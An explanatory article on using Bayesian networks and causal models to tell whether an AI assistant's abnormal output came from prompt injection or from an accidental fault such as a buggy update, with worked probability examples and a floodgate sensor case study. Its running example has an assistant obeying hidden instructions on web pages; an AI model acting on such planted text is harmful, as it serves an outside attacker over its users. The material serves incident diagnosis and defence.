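# Bayesian networks for finding the causes of adversarial attacks and abnormal model behaviour

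## Bayesian networks and the attacks and anomalies they are used to explain

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable with a probability distribution that depends on its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. An investigator enters observations, such as a stopped pump or a nonsensical chatbot reply, and computes the posterior of each possible cause, which is its probability given those observations. Engineers have tested the method mostly on industrial control systems and cloud services. Its use on machine-learning models and AI agents (programs that act on their own to pursue a goal) is newer, and there is less evidence about how well it works there.

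Bayesian networks are useful because one symptom can have several causes, each with its own remedy. Suppose a company's AI assistant starts recommending a product that nobody asked about. If the assistant is following hidden text on a web page, the company has to block the page and find out what else the assistant did under outside direction. But if a software update garbled the assistant's instructions, the company only has to roll back the update. A wrong diagnosis could leave the assistant exposed to the hidden text or waste days on a search for an intruder who doesn't exist.

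### Attacks, anomalies and ordinary faults

The names of the common attacks have fairly settled meanings, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) collect in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An adversarial example is an input modified so that a deployed model misclassifies it or misbehaves. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. In a jailbreak, a model's own user tries to get round the restrictions on its outputs with prompts. Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a resource that the model will read, such as the web page above.

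An anomaly is a departure from normal behaviour, meaning the behaviour that a statistical model of past behaviour predicts. It need not be malicious. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (Perusquía, Griffin and Villa, 2020) repeats an older demand that security models should separate harmless anomalies from malicious threats, which an anomaly detector does not do by itself.

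Faults without an attacker get less attention in this literature than they deserve. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design and implementation flaws also make AI systems fail, but treat them as out of scope. Anyone investigating a failure has to consider them. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks about worsening answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in its own products. One of them, which Willison (2026) singled out, was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different portion of traffic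 on a different schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. The model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three earlier infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in the summer of 2025.

### What brought it about, and who did it

"Attribution" is ambiguous in this field. Security specialists mostly use it to mean attribution to an actor, or finding out who did it. Cook (2016) notes that attribution of cyber attacks has no universally accepted definition, and cites one by Wheeler that concerns the identity or location of the attacker or of an intermediary. Attribution to a factor instead means finding what caused the event, such as a changed prompt, a poisoned data set or a bug.

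An incident in May 2025 shows the difference between identifying the factor behind abnormal behaviour and identifying the actor responsible. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted claims about the persecution of white South Africans in reply to users who had mostly asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification but, as the news outlet Cheddar observed, did not say who had made it, so the public learned only the factor. Knowing the factor was enough to act on: in the statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change had been made to the bot's prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) so that outsiders could review every change.

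Factor attribution also tends to come before the search for a culprit. According to *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, that search usually begins once investigators have decided there was foul play, and errant behaviour may turn out to come from an accidental flaw. Diagnostic Bayesian networks are used at the earlier stage, and a "cause" in such a network is a factor.

### The graph and its tables

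Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define a Bayesian network as a pair: a directed graph without cycles, and a probability distribution that factorises along it. The factorisation is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The probability of a complete set of values, one for each node, is the product of the probabilities of each node's value given its parents' values. For a node without parents, this is the prior probability of its value. When variables take a few discrete values, each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

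The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that it needs fewer numbers than a full joint distribution. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 joint combinations, but if none of them has more than three parents, their tables need at most eighty numbers in total. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state, and these probabilities also give posteriors. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is the total probability of the states that agree with the evidence and in which the hypothesis is true, divided by the total probability of all states that agree with the evidence.

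This definition does not mention causes. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, report the standard objection to a causal reading, which is that Bayes' rule can reverse an arrow in the graph but causation cannot be reversed. They still recommend drawing arrows from cause to effect, because people judge probabilities more easily in that direction. It is a further assumption that the arrows also show what would change if someone set a variable from outside.

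### Reading independence off the graph

The arrows an analyst leaves out matter as much as those they include, because each omission is a claim of independence. Three-node patterns are enough to show how this works.

In one possible chain, a malicious web page puts an instruction into the assistant's working text, and the instruction leads to abnormal output. Before anyone inspects the working text, finding a visit to that page in the browsing log makes abnormal output more probable. Once the text has been inspected, the log entry does not change that probability further, because the page could affect the output only through the text. Geiger and colleagues would call the path between page and output blocked.

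In a fork, one cause has two effects. For example, a faulty update might produce both abnormal output and slow responses. Slow responses are then evidence that the output will also be abnormal, but only until we know whether the update was faulty, because knowing the common cause blocks the path between its effects.

When two causes share an effect, observing the effect opens the path between them rather than blocking it. For example, an injected instruction and a faulty update are independent, so evidence for one does not change the probability of the other while nothing is known about the output. Once the abnormal output is observed, evidence for one can change the probability of the other. Observing only a consequence of the output, such as a customer's complaint, also opens the path.

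Geiger and colleagues build on a theorem that this path test finds all the independences that hold in every distribution with the given graph, and no others. Their algorithm runs in time proportional to the number of arrows. Before doing any arithmetic, an analyst can use it to identify the variables and tables that cannot affect the question, and so avoid the effort of eliciting them.

### Noisy-OR and the leak

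Conditional probability tables grow quickly as causes are added. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 numbers, nearly all of them for combinations that nobody has ever observed. The usual solution is the noisy-OR, a rule in which each present cause has an independent chance of producing the effect, called its strength. The effect is absent only if every present cause fails to produce it, so the probability of its absence is the product of their chances of failure. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, points out that the rule needs one number per cause instead of one per combination.

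No list of causes is complete. Analysts therefore add a leak, the chance that the effect occurs through causes the network does not list. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) treats it as one more cause that is always switched on. With the leak the rule becomes

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏ (1 − strength of each present cause)

Henrion's formula looks slightly different because the strengths he asks an expert for already include the background chance (the leak), so he has to divide it out. When the leak is small, the two versions are nearly the same.

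Henrion tested how well this simple rule matches expert judgment, using a network of about thirty variables for root disorders in apple trees, built with one plant pathologist. For one symptom, a loss of fine root hairs, an extended noisy-OR replaced eighteen separately assessed probabilities with five. The largest disagreement was 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.06. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and one crop, and attackers, unlike orchard diseases, can choose symptoms that mislead a diagnosis.

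### A worked example: the misbehaving assistant

Let M stand for abnormal output from an AI assistant, A for an injected instruction and U for a faulty update. Suppose, for illustration, that A has a prior probability of 0.01 and a strength of 0.8, U has a prior of 0.05 and a strength of 0.4, the two are independent, and the leak is 0.001. A faulty update is then five times as common as an injected instruction but half as likely to cause abnormal output.

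Two causes give four cases. When both are present, the chance of M is 1 − 0.999 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.880.

| Case | Prior probability | Chance of M | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor U | 0.9405 | 0.0010 | 0.00094 |
| A only | 0.0095 | 0.8002 | 0.00760 |
| U only | 0.0495 | 0.4006 | 0.01983 |
| Both | 0.0005 | 0.8801 | 0.00044 |

The products add up to P(M) ≈ 0.029. The two rows with an injected instruction contribute 0.00804 of that, so P(A|M) ≈ 0.28. The same division for the update gives P(U|M) ≈ 0.70. These two probabilities need not add up to one, because given M, both causes may be present (probability about 0.015) or neither (about 0.033).

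Observing abnormal output multiplies the probability of an injected instruction by 28 and that of a faulty update by 14. The update is still the more probable cause because its prior probability was much higher.

Now suppose that engineers examine the update. If they confirm that it was faulty, only the last two rows of the table remain possible, and the probability of an injected instruction drops from 0.28 to about 0.02. If they find that it was sound, only the other two rows remain, and the probability rises to about 0.89. Both changes come from evidence about the rival cause, without anyone examining a prompt.

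This is called explaining away. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel, 2013) credits the idea to Henrion and to Pearl, and defines it as the pattern in which, given an observed effect, a rise in the probability of one cause makes all the other causes less likely. Confirming one cause does not rule out the others. With the fault confirmed, the probability of an injected instruction is 0.02, still twice its prior, because an instruction on top of the fault would have made the abnormal output even more likely.

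Explaining away can also travel through several links. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of Harry, who sneezes in a stranger's house and may have either a cold or an allergy to cats. In their figures, the probability of a cold is 0.52 after the sneeze. Paw marks on the furniture point to a cat and lower it to about 0.27. Then a dog barks next door. The dog accounts for the paw marks, which weakens the case for a cat, and the probability of a cold, three steps away, rises to 0.44.

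### When the pattern weakens or reverses

The rise to 0.89 depends heavily on the leak. If the leak is 0.01 instead of 0.001, so that unlisted causes produce abnormal output in one session out of a hundred, ruling out the update raises the probability of an injected instruction only to about 0.45. Ruling out one cause is strong evidence for another only when the list of causes is nearly complete, and the leak is the analyst's estimate of how incomplete the list is. This is hard to estimate because it covers causes that nobody has thought of.

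Explaining away can reverse outright. Henrion and Druzdzel prove that, for two independent causes of an observed effect, it occurs exactly when

P(M | A and U) × P(M | neither) < P(M | A only) × P(M | U only)

The noisy-OR satisfies this condition. In the assistant example, the left side is about 0.0009 and the right side is about 0.32. But causes that must occur together to produce an effect do not behave like a noisy-OR. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, when there is smoke, learning that flammable material was present makes an ignition source more probable.

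An assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its filter catches nearly all injected instructions, and the faulty update disables the filter. The priors and the leak stay the same, but M now has a probability of 0.9 when both causes are present and only 0.01 when either is present alone. Given abnormal output, the probability of an injected instruction is again about 0.28. This time, confirming that the update was faulty raises it to about 0.48, and finding that the update was sound lowers it to about 0.09. An investigator who assumed a noisy-OR would stop investigating after confirming the faulty update, even though an attack had become more likely.

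### Where the numbers come from

Records of attacks are scarce, and organisations rarely share those they have. According to Perusquía and colleagues, one advantage of Bayesian networks is that they can combine different sources of knowledge, which partly makes up for the shortage. An analyst may take the frequency of faulty updates from a release log, ask a specialist how often injected instructions succeed, and estimate the leak from the abnormal outputs that remained unexplained after past inquiries. The arrows can also come from experts or from data.

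Rough probability estimates are often good enough, but not always. Henrion shows that errors shrink as they pass forward along a chain of uncertain causes, but reasoning backward from effect to cause can magnify them, especially when two pieces of evidence conflict. In his orchard network, the weather records suggested cold damage in the region, but the lack of any reports was evidence against it. The expert had estimated the probability of no reports, given cold damage, at 0.025, which made the posterior probability of cold damage 0.33. If he had estimated it at 0.1, the posterior would have been 0.67.

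Henrion also warns against confusing "almost certain" with "certain". Strong evidence can substantially raise the probability of an injected instruction whose prior is 0.001, but if the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero whatever the logs contain. Leaving a cause out of the network has much the same effect, except that its share of the probability goes to the leak, if the analyst has included one, or otherwise to the listed causes.

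## What it means to say that an attack caused a failure

In the assistant example, abnormal output raised the probability that an injected instruction was present to 0.28. An instruction can be present in the assistant's working text and have no effect, for example if the assistant ignores it. In an incident report, "the attack caused the failure" could mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of model to support it.

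| Claim | Question it answers | Model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | How probable is it that the attack took place, given the evidence? | A Bayesian network |
| Effect on the rate | How much more often would the system fail if someone launched such attacks? | A causal Bayesian network |
| Necessity | Would this failure have been absent without the attack? | A structural causal model |
| Actual causation | Did the attack bring this failure about, even if something else would have done so anyway? | A structural causal model that also records how the failure came about |

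The claim about the rate is general, like "smoking causes lung cancer". In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) calls this type causality and distinguishes it from actual causality, which concerns particular events, such as one smoker's illness. Incident reports are mostly about particular events, while most of the available data are about rates.

### Seeing an alarm and setting it off

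Suppose the company installs a detector that scans incoming pages for hidden instructions and writes an alarm to a log that nobody acts on. The alarm goes off in 90 per cent of sessions with an injected instruction and in 2 per cent of the others. With the earlier numbers, the probability of abnormal output is about 0.27 when there is an alarm and about 0.02 when there is none, so the alarm is a good predictor. But if an engineer triggers the alarm by hand or disconnects the detector, the probability stays at its overall value of 0.029.

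Triggering the alarm by hand is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. To compute its effects in a causal Bayesian network, the analyst deletes the alarm's conditional probability table, fixes the alarm at "on" and leaves every other table unchanged. The alarm then no longer depends on whether an instruction was injected, so it is no longer evidence of an injection. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes the same operation for equations, where the outside action overrides the mechanism that normally sets the variable and all other mechanisms keep working.

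An ordinary Bayesian network can fit the data perfectly and still get the causes wrong. If the logs hold only alarms and outputs, a network with a single arrow from alarm to abnormal output reproduces them exactly and gives the same 0.27. An engineer who read that arrow causally would expect to prevent failures by silencing the alarm. The engineer could not correct this mistake from the logs alone, and would have to know how the detector works or switch the alarm on and off and observe the outputs.

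The relationship between an attack and a failure can also be confounded, meaning that a third factor influences both. If attackers prefer assistants that run on old, unreliable software, the attacked assistants will fail more often than the rest even if the attacks have no effect. The assistant example avoids confounding only because its network has no common cause of injected instructions and abnormal output.

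### From rates to a single failure

Even failure rates measured by intervention do not show whether an attack caused a particular failure. If half of all sessions in a randomised test fail with the attack and half fail without it, the attack could have no effect. It could also ruin every session that would have gone well and rescue every session that would have gone badly. Both explanations fit the same rates, but only under the second would a session that failed under attack have succeeded without it.

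Distinguishing these explanations requires a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise. The noise represents whatever was peculiar to the session. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the noise, sets the suspected cause to a different value while keeping those updated probabilities, and recomputes the effect.

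Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), used such models to define what it means for an event to be a necessary or a sufficient cause. Let X be the cause and Y the effect, with 1 for "occurred" and 0 for "did not occur". Write Y₁ for the value Y would take if someone set X to 1, and Y₀ for its value if someone set X to 0. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

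PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a session with both an attack and a failure would not have failed without the attack. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that an attack would have made a session fail, given that the session had neither an attack nor a failure. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) also treats the probability that the cause is both necessary and sufficient (PNS), which is P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0).

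### The assistant with both causes present

Suppose engineers now confirm that the misbehaving assistant had received an injected instruction and was also running the faulty update. They would still have to determine whether the attack was necessary for the abnormal output, meaning that the output would have been normal without it.

The noisy-OR turns into a structural causal model if each cause gets a hidden switch. The attack's switch is on with probability 0.8, the update's with probability 0.4, and the leak occurs with probability 0.001, all independently. A cause "fires" when it is present and its switch is on, and the output is abnormal when at least one cause fires or the leak occurs. Four situations lead to abnormal output:

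| What happened | Probability beforehand | Probability given abnormal output |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attack fired | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.999 = 0.4795 | 0.545 |
| Only the update fired | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.999 = 0.0799 | 0.091 |
| Both fired | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.3200 | 0.364 |
| The leak occurred and at most one cause fired | 0.0007 | 0.001 |

The figures beforehand add up to 0.880, the chance of abnormal output with both causes present, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Given abnormal output, the probability that the attack fired is 0.8 / 0.880, or about 0.91. The probability that the attack was necessary, meaning that nothing else would have produced the abnormal output, is about 0.54. The difference of about 0.36 is the probability of overdetermination, in which the attack fired but the output would have been abnormal without it, nearly always because the update fired too. The update's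 probability of necessity is about 0.09.

Blocking the web page would have prevented this failure with probability 0.54. The probability that the hidden text worked on the assistant is 0.91, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to search for other victims. Rolling back the update without blocking the page would very probably not have prevented the failure.

Probabilities of necessity need not add up to one, because they are not shares of the blame. Here they add up to about 0.64. In the earlier variant, where the faulty update disables the assistant's filter, abnormal output is rare unless both causes are present. If neither cause ever prevents abnormal output, each was necessary with a probability of about 0.99 in that variant.

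The attack's probability of sufficiency equals its strength in the noisy-OR. In a session with the faulty update, no attack and normal output, adding the attack would have produced abnormal output with probability (0.8801 − 0.4006) / (1 − 0.4006) = 0.8. Tian and Pearl note that the psychologist Patricia Cheng calls this expression causal power, the effect of a cause when all other causes are suppressed.

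### What data can establish

The hidden switches were an assumption, and investigators usually have only rates. Tian and Pearl prove that rates are enough under two conditions. There must be no confounding, so that the observed rates with and without the cause equal the rates that an intervention would produce. The effect must also be monotonic in the cause, meaning that the cause never prevents the effect. Then

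PN = 1 − P(Y = 1 | X = 0) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

Under monotonicity, every session that would fail without the attack also fails with it. The failure rate without the attack divided by the rate with it is therefore the fraction of failures under attack that would have happened anyway, and one minus that ratio is the fraction that would not have happened without the attack. In sessions with the faulty update, the rate of abnormal output is 0.4006 without an injected instruction and 0.8801 with one, so the fraction of failures that needed the instruction is again 0.54. In sessions with an injected instruction, the rate is 0.8002 without the faulty update and 0.8801 with it, so the fraction that needed the update is 0.09.

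Courts have often required that an exposure at least double the rate of harm. Tian and Pearl show that, if there is no confounding, this rule is a cautious version of "more probable than not", because the probability of necessity (PN) must exceed 0.5 whenever the rate more than doubles. The attack meets the rule because it multiplies the failure rate by 2.2, but the update does not, because it multiplies the rate by only 1.1.

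Monotonicity may be false here, because the injected text might occasionally overwrite the instructions that the update had garbled and so rescue a session. If nobody can rule that out, the formula gives only a lower bound, and the upper bound is P(Y = 0 | X = 0) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1), capped at 1. The probability that the attack was necessary is then between 0.54 and 0.68, and the probability that the update was necessary is between 0.09 and 0.23. These bounds are sharp, so the same data cannot narrow them without a further assumption. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends such bounds to variables with more than two values. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators for PN and PS, and notes that monotonicity and the alternative it considers may both fail in practice.

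Confounding is a bigger problem. Unless we assume there is none, observational data leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1, even under monotonicity. The data do give PNS an upper bound, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) restates as P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0), with a lower bound of zero. When attacks and failures are rare, this upper bound is nearly useless because sessions with neither make up almost the whole sum. In the assistant example, it is 0.98.

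An experiment and an observational study can together establish what neither can alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the manufacturer can argue that the probability that the drug was necessary for his death (the probability of necessity, or PN) is only 0.125. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who declined it. The combined data give a PN of 1, even though the observational data alone look better for the manufacturer than the trial does.

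The trial shows that 1.4 per cent of all patients would die without the drug. The 28 who declined it and died are also 1.4 per cent of the 2,000 patients observed, so they account for everyone who would have died without it. The drug must therefore have killed the two patients who took it and died. The logic is sound, although the example uses contrived numbers and leaves out sampling error.

A security team could combine observational data from incident logs with experimental data from deliberate attacks on a test copy, provided that the copy fails as the real system does. The team could also use the two sources to check monotonicity, the assumption that the attack never prevents a failure. If the assumption holds, attacking every session must produce a failure rate at least as high as the overall rate in the logs, and attacking none must produce a rate no higher than that. If the results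 break either condition, the assumption is wrong or the copy doesn't represent the real system well, though meeting both conditions doesn't prove monotonicity.

### Where the but-for test fails

Necessity is the but-for test used in law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a suspected cause passes this test. The test gives the wrong answer in two kinds of case, even when every fact is known.

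Suppose a recipe page and a travel page both carry hidden instructions to recommend the same product. The assistant reads and follows both, though either would have been enough. Removing just one page would not have prevented the recommendation, so neither passes the but-for test, even though the two pages together fully explain the recommendation. The test gives the correct answer if the company wants to know whether blocking one page would have helped, but it is useless for listing the causes of the failure because it leaves out both pages.

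Whether an event passes the test for being a cause can depend on a threshold. In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies pass the test. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter passes, and if it takes 50, neither does. The same would be true of two attackers flooding one server with traffic.

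The other difficult case is pre-emption, where one cause acts and thereby stops another from acting. In a variant of the story, the recipe page also tells the assistant to stop browsing, so the assistant never opens the travel page. If the recipe page had been clean, the assistant would have opened the travel page and obeyed it. Again, neither page counts as a cause under the but-for test, but this time the travel page really had no effect.

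Tian and Pearl acknowledge that PN and PS are too crude for processes with several stages. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A bank checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Under the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection, because a man with her credit would have failed the check and a woman with good credit would still have been rejected. In a probabilistic version of the example, measures in the PN and PS family assign comparable responsibility to her credit and her gender, although the bank never checked her credit.

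### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The remedy that Halpern and Pearl propose is to run the but-for test while holding part of the story fixed. For the pre-empted travel page, the model needs variables for what the assistant did as well as for what the pages contained:

- obeys recipe page = recipe page carries an instruction
- obeys travel page = travel page carries an instruction, and assistant does not obey recipe page
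- abnormal output = obeys recipe page, or obeys travel page

The assistant obeyed the recipe page and not the travel page. If we hold "obeys travel page" at its actual value, "no", and clean up the recipe page, the abnormal output disappears, so the recipe page was a cause. By the same test, the travel page was not a cause. Cleaning it up changes nothing, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, because the assistant still obeys the recipe page.

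In the version that Halpern gave in 2015, an event, or a set of events taken together, is an actual cause of an effect under three conditions:

1. The events and the effect all happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if these had kept their actual values while the events had been different, the effect would have been absent.
3. No smaller part of the set satisfies the first two conditions.

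If no variables are frozen, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test, so everything that passes that test is a cause. When the assistant obeys both pages, freezing variables doesn't make either page a cause by itself, because the effect disappears only if both pages are changed. The pair is then the cause, and each page is what Halpern calls part of a cause. For the assistant with an injected instruction and a faulty update, his definition makes the attack a cause by itself with a probability of about 0.54 and at least part of a cause with a probability of about 0.91, which is the same gap of 0.36 as before.

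This works only if the model contains the right variables. If the model records only what the pages contained, it treats them symmetrically, and no definition can identify which one caused the failure. Halpern and Pearl apply this point to courts, where a lawyer trying to show that one gunman's shot was fatal and another's was not needs a fact that differs between the two stories, such as the side from which the bullet entered. For the assistant, a log of the pages it opened would provide that fact.

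### Two revisions

Halpern recounts how the definition reached this form in stages. The original 2001 version let an analyst go beyond freezing variables and test a cause in an imagined setting where other variables took values they never had, as long as the cause still produced the effect there. Under that version, each of two sufficient attacks is a full cause, because it would have been decisive had the other been absent.

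Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003. One man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't shoot. A third man loads his own gun and kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun counted as a cause of the death, because it would have been decisive if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 journal version ruled this out by requiring the effect to follow from the cause even when only part of the imagined setting holds.

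In a later counterexample due to Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and the definition correctly counts only A's voters as causes of the victory. If a third candidate runs but gets no votes, B's two supporters also become causes of A's victory, because one can imagine an election in which their switching to the third candidate would have produced a tie. In another counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the definition makes the antidote a cause of the drinker's survival. By the same reasoning, a company could credit its filter with preventing a failure when no one had attacked the system.

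Halpern's 2015 revision allows variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, B's voters no longer count as causes, and the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use poison. The new version is strictly more demanding, because anything it counts as part of a cause was already a cause under both earlier versions.

### What critics object to

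Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to prove any definition right, and at least one case remains a problem for all three versions. In this case, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. If the poisoning is held fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though the coffee would not have been poisoned without it. Halpern addresses this by disregarding scenarios that are less normal than what happened, such as the assassin poisoning unprotected coffee. I would not expect this to work well in security, where an opponent looks for whatever the defenders thought abnormal.

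Which pages count as causes also depends on which variables the modeller includes. When the assistant obeyed two pages together, each page was part of a cause. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for "the travel page acted alone", which is true only when the travel page carries an instruction and the recipe page does not. The output is now abnormal if the recipe page carries an instruction or the travel page acted alone, so the model behaves as before in every combination. But freezing the new variable at "no" makes the recipe page the sole cause. Adding a variable for "the recipe page acted alone" instead would make the travel page the sole cause.

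Halpern illustrates this point with lightning and a dropped match. He considers it a strength, since adding a variable signals that the modeller cares about that part of the mechanism. Halpern and Pearl likewise argue that people should debate which model better represents the world. That is reasonable in academic discussion, but in an investigation the party choosing the variables may have something to hide. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* examines what makes a model apt for analysing causation.

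Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes a safeguard called the principle of presumption, under which a possible cause counts as pre-empted only if there is independent evidence that it was. He argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate it. Investigators can follow the principle whichever definition they use, by not ruling out the travel page as a cause until a log shows that the assistant never opened it.

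Andreas and Guenther (2022) reject testing for counterfactual dependence in special settings, arguing that even sophisticated versions of this approach fail on some standard cases. They instead remove the information about whether the effect occurred, then check whether the effect will occur if the candidate cause does. They claim that their analysis handles more cases, including overdetermination and pre-emption.

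Computation is a more practical obstacle. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete even under the 2015 definition, so no known method is fast on all large models. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search limited to an hour on inexpensive hardware ran out of time at 17 variables. Their alternative samples many choices of which variables to freeze and averages the results into a graded score. It could handle models up to a limit somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and still attributed 85 per cent of cases correctly with 89 variables. However, it needs a fitted causal model to simulate counterfactuals, and sampling can miss a cause that shows up only under a rare choice of frozen variables.

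## Telling an attack from an accidental fault

These calculations need probabilities, but records of attacks are scarce. Experts on Dutch water management told researchers at Delft University of Technology that cyber attacks on their installations were rare or unknown. Data on those few attacks were secret, as were reports on ordinary technical failures. The researchers therefore asked specialists for every arrow and probability in their Bayesian network, a process called expert elicitation.

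The network in the floodgate study is designed to help floodgate operators when a water-level sensor sends wrong measurements. A gate that closes on a false reading delays cargo ships, and one that opens on a false reading can cause a flood. *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems* (Chockalingam, 2020) explains why operators need to know the cause of a problem. If an attacker is falsifying a sensor's measurements, replacing the sensor doesn't help, because the attacker still has a way in.

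### The floodgate network

The network has three layers. The top layer contains contributing factors, such as easy physical access to the sensor or poor maintenance. Arrows lead from these factors to a single variable in the middle layer, the major cause of the wrong measurements, which is either an intentional attack or an accidental technical failure. Arrows lead from that variable to nine test results in the bottom layer, including suspicious network traffic, a deteriorated cable, and correct readings after someone cleans the sensor.

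The researchers collected the factors and tests in a workshop with five specialists and from nine usable questionnaires. For such discussions, *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams to Distinguish between Intentional Attacks* recommends an extended fishbone diagram, with contributing factors on one side of the problem and observations on the other. Five experts later reviewed the finished graph and made no changes.

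The network has no arrows directly from the factors to the tests, so it treats the factors as irrelevant to the tests once the operator knows that the cause was a technical failure. This simplification is not quite right, because cleaning is more likely to fix a failed sensor at a site where marine organisms grow than at a clean site, yet the network gives both the same chance. It therefore understates how strongly a successful cleaning at a fouled site indicates a technical failure.

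### Nine numbers instead of 256

After merging similar answers, the researchers had 14 yes-or-no factors. The middle variable would have needed a probability for each of the 16,384 combinations of these factors. They reduced the factors to eight groups by adding intermediate nodes. For example, they combined exposure to severe weather, biological fouling and passing ships into "location susceptible to external factors". That left 256 combinations, still far too many to ask anyone to estimate.

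A noisy-OR would have reduced the number further, but all its causes push in the same direction. In the floodgate network, five of the eight factors favour an attack: easy physical access, easy network access, software in the sensor, no firmware updates and no check on the integrity of the data. The other three favour a technical failure: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference and an exposed location. The researchers used the DeMorgan rule, which Maaskant and Druzdzel, in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, devised for such mixtures. It extends the noisy-OR with inhibitors, factors that can each cancel the effect:

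P(attack | factors present) = [1 − (1 − leak) × ∏ (1 − vᵢ)] × ∏ (1 − dⱼ)

vᵢ is the strength of each factor present that favours an attack, and dⱼ is the strength of each inhibitor present. The expression in square brackets is the noisy-OR from the assistant example. The formula multiplies it by each present inhibitor's chance of failing to cancel the effect. It needs five factor strengths, three inhibitor strengths and one leak, which is nine numbers in total.

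The floodgate study keeps its experts' answers secret but publishes a few rows of the resulting table. They show how the rule behaves when all five factors that favour an attack are present:

| Factors favouring a technical failure | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Poor maintenance only | 0.24 |
| No shielding only | 0.38 |
| Exposed location only | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.02 |

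Poor maintenance cuts the probability of attack to about a quarter of 0.97, so its strength must be about 0.75. The same calculation gives about 0.61 for missing shielding and 0.75 for an exposed location. Multiplying 0.97 by one minus each strength (0.25, 0.39 and 0.25) gives about 0.02, as in the last row.

In the first row, the network gives a surprisingly high probability, 97 per cent, that wrong measurements from a well-maintained but accessible sensor are due to an attack, before anyone runs a test. If the five factors were equally strong and the leak negligible, each would have a strength of about 0.5. Attacks would then cause half of the wrong measurements from an easily reached sensor with no other risk factor, even though experts in the sector report hardly any attacks. The researchers had told the experts to assume a substantial threat and a highly critical floodgate, which may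 partly explain the high probability. Some experts may also have answered the easier question of how much the factor would help an attacker.

### Asking about an inhibitor

The questions are also hard to word, because an inhibitor's strength shows only when there is something to inhibit. As Maaskant and Druzdzel point out, it makes little sense to ask how rain affects a bonfire that nobody has lit. They therefore ask for the probability of the effect with some cause present (p) and the probability when the inhibitor is present as well (q), and calculate the inhibitor's strength as 1 − q/p. A sample question on the poster for *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences* is accordingly about a patient who has both flu and pneumonia, and how probable it is that aspirin will leave the patient without a fever.

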